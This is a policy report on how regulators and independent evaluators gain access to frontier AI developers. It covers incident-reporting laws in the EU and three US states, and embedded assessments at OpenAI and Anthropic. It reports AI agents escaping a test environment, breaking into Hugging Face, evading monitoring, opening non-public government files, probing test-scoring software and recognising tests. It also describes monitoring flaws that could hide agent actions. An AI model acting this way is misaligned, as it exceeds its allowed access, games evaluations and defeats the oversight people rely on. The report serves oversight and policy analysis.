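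The AI Office sent its first requests under the new powers to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* stresses that a request is not a finding that a company broke the rules. Because so many companies were asked about the same subjects, the exercise looks more like a horizontal examination in banking than a response to one worrying event. The Commission has shown that it is willing to use Article 91, but not yet that it can obtain and interpret a dangerous evaluation result.

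Interpreting the data may be the harder part. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an equally capable model. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such judgements, so that each developer has to explain its choice at every one. An authority that receives scores continuously would need this even more, because it would have less time to find out how developers arrived at each score.

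### What California, New York and Illinois receive

The three state laws share most of their text. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place most duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500m when related companies are included. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from these documents, which state officials generally see at the same time as the public.

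Developers give the state two kinds of information in confidence. The first is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to send one every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the state. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also allows a different schedule, but only if the state office agrees to it. A developer in California could therefore switch to sending summaries every six months if it could defend that interval as reasonable.

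Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. California gives them 15 days from discovering the incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but this report goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, so the office that collects AI incident reports may hear of it later.

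The report requires little detail. A developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies and adds a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. If an incident takes months to understand, an authority would learn much more from the European Code's updates every four weeks.

New York goes further than California by requiring large developers to register and by authorising a new office in the Department of Financial Services to write additional rules. These could add reporting requirements, for example on what a developer does after an incident. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

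The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Legislators in California and New York considered a similar duty but removed it before their bills became law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Illinois auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The state then receives a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so the private auditor will see more of the developer's safety records than the state will.

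The start dates in Illinois also differ by duty. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives a date one year later for the duty to publish a safety framework. The section on incidents contains no later date, so the 72-hour deadline apparently applies from the start of 2027.

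| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
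| Usual recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Internal deployment | Incidents and the safety framework; no Model Report before a model reaches the market | Incidents, and risk summaries every three months or on the developer's own schedule | Incidents, and risk summaries every three months or on an agreed schedule | Incidents, and risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
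| Power to ask for more | Documents, access to models, source code | None in the act | New reporting rules | Redacted audit report |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one | Civil penalties, with no right for individuals to sue |

### A model breaks out of a test

The deadlines apply only to events that a developer must report. Suppose engineers test a model's hacking skills in a closed environment. Overnight the model finds a way onto the internet and copies files from another company's server, much as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in 2026. The engineers shut it down in the morning. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is small.

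The three American states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, from a single incident
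- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Since the break-out caused no injury or enormous damage, only the clause on deception can apply. If the model went through a badly configured firewall and left ordinary records of what it did, it probably deceived nobody, and the developer does not have to file an incident report in any of the three states. If it disguised its traffic or deleted its logs, the clause probably does apply. The developer might still argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit such behaviour, although the engineers wanted the model to attack practice targets, not to deceive the people running the test.

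The developer also has to judge whether the event demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it decides that it does, it would have to report the event to California within 15 days and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. Otherwise, the states would have no report they could use to question that decision. The break-out might also appear in the next summary of internal-use risks if the company treats testing as internal use and includes the event in a formal assessment.

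The answer in Europe is different, but also unclear. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, argues that the reporting duty depends on the definition of "serious incident". Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copying a few files leads to none of these outcomes, unless the files contained personal data, in which case the developer may have breached rules that protect a fundamental right.

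The Code of Practice nevertheless applies its five-day reporting deadline to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. A developer that has signed the Code would probably have to report the break-in on that basis. One that hasn't signed could argue that a voluntary code can't widen a definition in the AI Act. The Commission could respond that the term needs a broader reading in Article 55, which concerns models, because Article 3 was written for AI systems. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a developer's lawyers can defend either position.

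The stolen-weights clause leaves a similar gap in the United States. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was injured, the clause would not require a report in any of the three states, although the theft could put a dangerous model permanently beyond the developer's control. The European Code would require the developer to report the theft within five days.

Legislators could fix both problems by requiring developers to report every unplanned exit from a test environment and every theft of weights, with no condition about harm. This would produce more reports of trivial events, and an office with few staff might struggle to sort them. But keeping a harm condition leaves the most important judgement to the company with the most to lose from a report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) also lists, among California's remaining tasks, making sure that the government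 receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Systems the authority does not know exist

A better list of incidents would still show officials only failures. To examine a model before it fails, they have to know that it exists. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with models that a company uses only internally. An authority normally establishes that the law covers an activity, then demands information, and then checks whether the company complies. But to establish that the law covers an internal model, the authority needs to know the model's computing power, capabilities and uses. It can't compel the company to reveal these facts until it has established that the law applies.

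Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the US Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights on request, which is deeper access than any of the three states has. But the department would have to know whom to ask, and the bill's main sanction, a ban on deployment, applies only when a model leaves the company. A developer could run a powerful model internally for years without answering to the department, unless an employee reported it.

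Through registration, New York will know which large developers operate there, but not which models each of them runs. The European notification duty is more specific, because developers must tell the Commission about a particular model. But one model can be turned into many systems. A company might train one copy on its own code, strip the safeguards from another and connect several more so that they work together. The Commission would know about the original model but may not know about any of these systems.

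State laws are also vague about when internal deployment begins. Developers must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but none of the laws defines the term. Kwon and Casper suggest tying duties to what a system does, for instance whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with weaker safeguards. They also consider a threshold based on the total computing power a company uses to run the system. This is easier to verify and harder to evade, but it would cover some harmless systems that do a lot of routine work and miss some dangerous ones that do little.

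For continuous access, the most useful remedy would be a register of systems. Whenever the developer started to use a new version internally, it would add an entry listing the tools the version can reach, the safeguards it runs with and the evaluations it has undergone. Officials could ask for the records behind any entry. A developer could still leave a system out, but the omission would be a violation that an employee, an auditor or a later incident could expose.

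### The legal powers that continuous access needs

A **register of covered firms** is the easiest of these powers to create, and the four laws already contain most of it. In New York, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model. The statement names the developer's main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, charges them the cost of administering the law, and can fine a company that hasn't filed $1,000 a day. Illinois requires a similar statement every year. The Commission keeps a list of models with systemic risk. California has no register, so officials have to work out which companies the law covers.

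The **power to demand and inspect** is much rarer. The Commission has it, within the limits of Articles 91 and 92. In New York, a developer's contacts must receive the office's questions, but the RAISE Act does not expressly require answers. The office could probably require more through its rule-making power, perhaps even a report whenever a model crosses a danger threshold, because the state legislature allowed any additional reporting that serves safety and transparency. A developer might challenge such a broad rule in court. In California, developers must keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but SB 53 gives officials no right to see them. The Attorney General would have to rely on general investigative powers under other laws.

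Regulators can also get information from employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Illinois protects employees too. New York's RAISE Act has no such provision, so the state depends more on what companies choose to report, despite its shorter deadline.

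**Confidentiality** has the widest coverage. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, and limit which officials can read the summaries. Illinois also protects auditors' working papers. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover trade secrets. New York's law appears to cite the wrong section. It exempts internal-use assessments submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably overlook the error, but a company's lawyers may not want to rely on that.

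A bigger problem for continuous access is that the states protect only particular documents, such as incident reports and summaries, from public disclosure. Raw evaluation results sent to a state office might not count as either, and the developer would then depend on a general exemption for trade secrets, which might not apply. A legislator who wanted continuous access would need to exempt everything the office receives through it.

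None of the four laws properly **limits the use of volunteered information to punish developers**. The states excuse a false statement that a developer made in good faith and with good reason, but they don't protect a developer that honestly reports its own mistake. In California, a developer that reveals it skipped a test required by its own safety framework gives the Attorney General evidence for a penalty of up to $1m. The Commission must take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine, which may lead to a lower fine but doesn't guarantee one. An AI law could go further and, as in aviation, waive the fine for an honest mistake that the developer reports promptly and completely.

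**Permission to share** varies between laws, which would matter in an emergency. California's law allows officials to send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but does not extend this permission to internal-use summaries. Under their laws, California and Illinois would have difficulty warning another state directly, even though the same developers operate across states. The New York office can send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to any other governmental body it chooses. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement.

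Sharing may become more important because all three states can let a developer follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. In New York, the developer must still send the state a copy of each report when it files the federal one. California and Illinois have no such condition, so their officials might stop receiving incident reports altogether unless the federal government passed them on.

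**Graded sanctions** exist only in Europe. The Commission can move from a dialogue to a formal request, an evaluation, a binding commitment, a corrective measure, a fine and the withdrawal of a model from the market. This sequence resembles the enforcement pyramid of responsive regulation. The American states have little except a civil penalty, which the Attorney General has to win in court. In California and New York, the main penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but risks no fine under these provisions if it doesn't.

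The penalties are also small. A developer that hid an incident and committed three violations in doing so (a missing report, a misleading statement and a breach of its own framework) would pay at most $3m in California and $7m in New York. Both sums are well below the $15m that disclosure cost the developer in the earlier calculation. Only the European maximum penalty is high enough to make disclosure cheaper than concealment.

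### Proposals that would go further

The most detailed American plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It is a blueprint, not yet a bill. It would cover developers that have started a training run of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100m on training in the past year, and would apply to internal use of models as well as release. Federal officials would test models, and a dedicated team of them, modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks, would inspect each developer's safety practices.

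ARI explains that both tests and inspections are necessary because tests can show that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while inspections can show that the developer never ran the test. Private evaluators could take over some of the work later, but only in fields where the government had certified that enough qualified firms existed. The government would keep doing some of the examinations itself so that it could still check the private evaluators' work.

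The blueprint also includes regular filings on one subject, the automation of AI research. Developers would report quarterly on measures such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of that work's results that a person checks, and would report any material change within four business days. ARI adapted this from the rules for American public companies, which file quarterly accounts and announce major events in between. ARI singles out automated research because such research could speed up every other danger and outpace the government's schedule for updating its standards.

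In the 20-week example at the start, the alarming hacking result in week 3 would not trigger one of these filings. But each developer's safety framework would have to specify when the developer notifies the federal government. Officials would set minimum standards for that framework, so they could require notice as soon as a model crosses a threshold. If the danger were severe and imminent, senior officials could halt the model's development or internal use for 72 hours, and would then have to ask a court for more time.

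ARI comes closer than any existing law to removing penalties for candour. It would not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect developers that corrected their own filing errors in good faith. It would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records. However, what a developer reports could still lead to stricter reporting duties. Filings would be confidential and exempt from public-records requests, and the regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

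Congress would also have to decide what happens to the state laws. ARI would let states go beyond the federal minimum, whereas the Trump administration recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws it considers burdensome, according to CSIS. An executive order of December 2025 had already set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a developer's agreement with a federal agency could reduce what California receives even without a new act of Congress. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts are at an earlier stage, and only Michigan's would require outside audits.

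Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, as Martino Lena reported in November 2026. The arrangement would be similar to having resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Article 92 of the AI Act gives officials access to a model for a particular evaluation, which is probably too narrow a basis for a permanent presence. The Commission would need either an amendment to the Act or the consent of the developers, most of which are American.

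Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation would require frontier developers operating there to allow independent evaluations and to notify the government quickly of incidents. It had not passed by 11 November 2026, according to the trade press article *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). The proposal followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed government files linked to an old Medicare data portal. If the final text defines an incident by physical harm or large losses, as the American states do, the Australian government might not hear about the next case of this kind either.

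## Observed practice: the access AI developers have given so far

The law gives officials few ways to inspect frontier developers, so most of what outsiders know about their internal systems comes from access they granted voluntarily. Until recently, that access usually meant testing a model over the internet, much as a customer would use it. In 2026 some developers began letting evaluators work with their internal systems, at first one researcher for three weeks and later whole teams.

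### The first embedded assessments

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a study of the AI agents the companies use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In March METR also conducted what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that METR said was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote test would probably have missed that one. The pilot tested whether the system noticed bad behaviour, but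 METR's account doesn't mention any check of how Anthropic's staff responded to alarms.

The second embedded assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's models also evaded the company's monitoring. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

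OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems. The researchers initially had two days on site, and OpenAI asked them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not query the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

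The amount of material was a bigger problem. METR's August 2026 report put the number of agents at about 1,200, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people couldn't read that much in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

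One of the main findings was that OpenAI's agents seemed driven by an effort to figure out how the test's scoring software worked. This is a judgement about motives drawn from a huge number of transcripts, so errors by the AI readers could distort it more easily than they could distort the basic facts of the break-in. Being on site did help the researchers, who could ask how OpenAI had put together the records and who requested a fuller set of transcripts when they noticed limitations in the first one.

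METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only under escort and on devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitoring system.

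OpenAI received a 61-page report on these weaknesses. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the review ended, and the researchers had no right to reveal whether OpenAI had removed anything from it. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood had verified the fixes. A regulator that relied on the summary would have learned of the weaknesses ten weeks late, without enough detail to check the fixes itself.

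Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill can still publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR's criticisms included the sample size and questions of a survey Anthropic had relied on. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for such work, although developers give it access and free use of their models. METR has acknowledged that these benefits give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

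### What governments have been able to test

Government testers have also depended on developers' consent. CAISI, the American testing institute, has voluntary agreements with five developers, any of which can decline a test. CAISI can warn of a danger but cannot order a developer to respond to it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is in much the same position. In a description of its approach, AISI lists several occasions for a new test, including when a model overtakes the previous best during training or after release, when a released system changes significantly, such as by gaining new tools, and when outsiders discover a new way to get more out of a model or around its safeguards. AISI can often find out about changes to released systems and new techniques itself, because they happen largely in public, but it needs the developer to tell it about a leap in capability during training.

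The European Commission had even less leverage in its talks with OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026, when both companies could still refuse it access. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, which would have let officials follow how the company deployed the model. According to The Decoder, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested access to Anthropic's Mythos.

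Regnier also could not say whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or the Commission department responsible for digital policy would use the access that OpenAI was offering. He promised the necessary precautions but did not explain how the recipient would protect a model with advanced hacking capabilities from theft or misuse. The Commission's new power to demand access doesn't settle either question. A developer can reasonably object to handing over a dangerous model if the authority can't name the people who will receive it.

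### An incident that took 84 days to report

Access by invitation also leaves a government dependent on the developer to report incidents that affect the government's own systems. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the incident as part of a wave that came to light after the attack on Hugging Face.

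The 84 days consist of a detection delay, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and a notification delay, when it knew but had not yet told the government. The detection delay was longer whichever day in August OpenAI found out. The delays were 44 and 40 days if it found out on 1 August, and 74 and 10 days if it found out on 31 August.

Most forms of continuous access shorten only the second delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the event within 72 hours of discovering it, Australia would have heard between 4 August and 3 September. That is a week or more earlier than it did, but still at least 47 days after the agent opened the files. An automatic feed of confirmed incidents would have saved three more days.

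To shorten the first delay, someone has to monitor what agents do before anyone suspects a problem. A regulator with the right to search agents' logs could set up an automatic alert for any contact with a government website, and might have seen this contact on the day it happened. The alert would also have produced many false alarms, since agents often visit such sites for innocent reasons. An American regulator that saw the alert would then have needed legal permission to warn Australia.

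The other approach is to improve the developer's own monitoring. The METR and Redwood reviews found the kind of flaw that lets an agent's actions go unnoticed, although there is no sign that those flaws played a part in the Medicare case. A regulator that received the results of such reviews could insist on repairs, which might make every later incident quicker to detect.

### How to design an embedded assessment

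Charnock and colleagues want every embedded assessment to cover monitoring, restrictions on what internal agents can do and access, and alignment, which here means whether models behave as their developers intend.

To test monitoring, evaluators would check whether the software covers the agents whose actions matter most and reliably flags harmful behaviour, and whether staff then act on the warnings. To test the restrictions, they could instruct a capable model to break out of one of the sandboxes the developer uses, and measure how long the escape goes unnoticed. Charnock and colleagues know of no such trial so far. Developers may resist one because detailed knowledge of their defences would be very useful to an attacker.

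The need for access during training is clearest for alignment. As OpenAI trained its o3 model, the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model that recognises tests may behave well only during them, and its reasoning may stop showing that recognition before training ends. Apollo Research therefore argues that testing the finished model is not enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate checkpoints, training data, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs.

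Automated alignment tests can miss dangerous tendencies. Anthropic's tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model it called Hacker-Opus, even though the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A regulator receiving those test results instantly would have seen nothing seriously wrong.

Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should be able to see whatever employees who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers, can see. This standard makes disputes easier to settle, because both sides can ask whether one of those employees would get the document. But it also means evaluators can't see what is withheld from those employees. For example, if executives don't show the risk team plans for the next training run, the evaluators won't see them either.

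A serious incident or a major change would prompt an extra investigation. If a developer isn't ready for continuous assessment, Charnock and colleagues would accept, as a temporary measure, regular visits that evaluators can extend if they find something. They also list the option of unannounced visits, which would give a developer less chance to prepare.

Publication causes the most friction. One proposal would let a developer remove sensitive information from a report, but not a finding that merely embarrasses it, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the missing material affected the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats an evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Common standards would help readers compare evaluators. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry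 ministry (ISED), proposes disclosure principles that would apply to both government agencies and private organisations.

Apollo Research warns in its principles that a developer could ignore the findings. To prevent this, Charnock and colleagues propose making one senior employee formally responsible for the response and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. The developer would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress. Publishing this information would not force the developer to act, but it would let others see whether it had.

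### What followed the promises of September 2026

Developers have adopted parts of this design. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported. The accord is voluntary, and a company could satisfy that wording while giving the evaluator much less access than an employee has.

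Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

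Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. METR did not get these terms easily. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report and needs permission to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also due to provide evaluators, but it works with another part of Anthropic to sell AI tools to businesses. When NPR asked about this conflict of interest, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address it.

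The first result of the new access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the removals and listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might have disagreed.

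On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The pilots differ in scope:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would be able to tell.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. A second assessment will cover monitoring.
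- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team, decides on any request for further access, and bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The last restriction matters most for continuous access, because outsiders can't study those models in any other way. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

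Apollo Research faces a different restriction. Its evaluators can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that OpenAI approves in advance which employees they can talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they have to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This would probably discourage an engineer from complaining about a manager. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

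OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluators exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It has linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that the pilots may fulfil the accord and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but argues that the pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's description of its access supports that argument. By late November, Anthropic had largely done what it promised in September, while OpenAI had agreed to something narrower.

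| Assessment | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Redaction of sensitive information |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days on site | No queries to the model involved; no direct access to infrastructure data | Public report in August |
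| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Two people, three weeks | Some technical staff; escorts on site | Broad summary only; no right to disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, ongoing | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people, four months | Selected models and data; approved staff | Redactions; staff remarks need confirmation |
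| Transluce at OpenAI, from early December | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

### Secrets, liability and cost

Developers are understandably reluctant, because an evaluator who works inside a company may overhear a conversation about an unreleased technique or notice how its engineers solve a problem, and no contract can make the evaluator forget it. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what evaluators can take away by having them use company devices and checking any notes that leave the building. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior American bank examiners. They argue that with strong enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to leave for a rival at any time.

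This answer works better for documents than for judgements about risk. The rate at which a developer's research is speeding up is both a trade secret and a measure of danger, so redaction can't protect the secret while keeping the public fully informed. METR ran into this problem in its November assessment of Anthropic, despite having unusually good terms.

Liability is harder to manage. Evaluators may find that a safeguard doesn't work as the company has publicly claimed, and their notes can end up in court. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that it is safer not to have an independent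 expert describe such incidents.

Charnock and colleagues reply that developers have to accept much of this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything damaging would not reassure anyone. The parties can still agree that the developer may correct factual errors and publish a response, and that it will be told of any legal demand for the evaluator's records in time to contest it. Charnock and colleagues also mention a clause that would let the developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but if companies withdrew after bad results, the published assessments would make the industry look safer than it is.

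They also admit that voluntary assessments expose only the companies that agree to them. This is one of the best arguments for a legal requirement, since a duty on every large developer removes the advantage of refusing.

Cost is the weakest of the three objections. Vetting people, issuing laptops, providing escorts and arranging legal agreements take staff time, but companies already do most of this for new employees. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident temporarily slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An assessment that prevented one such incident would probably save enough to pay for many more assessments. The burden is heavier for evaluators, because few organisations have staff who can do the work.

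### If a regulator received the findings

METR has to publish to have any influence, and outside readers never see what Anthropic removes. A regulator could act on the complete report without publishing the sensitive parts. OpenAI has already agreed that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so a law could add the regulator as a second recipient. The public version would still matter, because without it nobody could tell whether the regulator had ignored a warning.

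A regulator with a legal mandate would also have more bargaining power than outside evaluators have now. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. At least 20 are often necessary, according to an industry standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that only a legal mandate would change this. A regulator could set a minimum testing period and choose its own staff without submitting their names for approval. The developer would still need some way to object to a person who posed a genuine security risk.

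A regulator could also check whether a developer's repairs work. METR and Redwood had to report OpenAI's own description of its repairs. An official with inspection powers could return a month later, repeat the attack on the monitoring system and order further work if it succeeded again.

Staff might be less candid with regulators, however. An engineer may tell a METR researcher that a safeguard is unreliable, but say nothing to an official whose notes could support a fine. Staff would be most wary where the law doesn't protect companies that volunteer their mistakes. One solution is to let independent evaluators keep talking to staff and require them to pass on only serious findings. But Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first wait for the company's own procedures to fail. If a danger grew within days, that wait could cause the kind of delay in notification that Australia experienced.

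### What a few pilots can prove

Both completed reviews of monitoring systems found flaws that the developer had missed, and each took one or two people about three weeks. These results are strong evidence that outsiders with good access can find problems, and they make it hard to argue that a developer's own checks are enough. They also suggest that more flaws remain, since neither review covered everything the company's agents were doing.

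A reassuring result would prove much less, because if evaluators can study only a small part of a developer's records, finding nothing there is weak evidence about the rest. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs comments on the METR team at Anthropic. He says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners works against the company. The Federal Reserve's figures support him, since a typical large bank in New York had about 21 supervisors in 2014. Krell's firm sells security services, but the difference in staffing doesn't depend on his interests.

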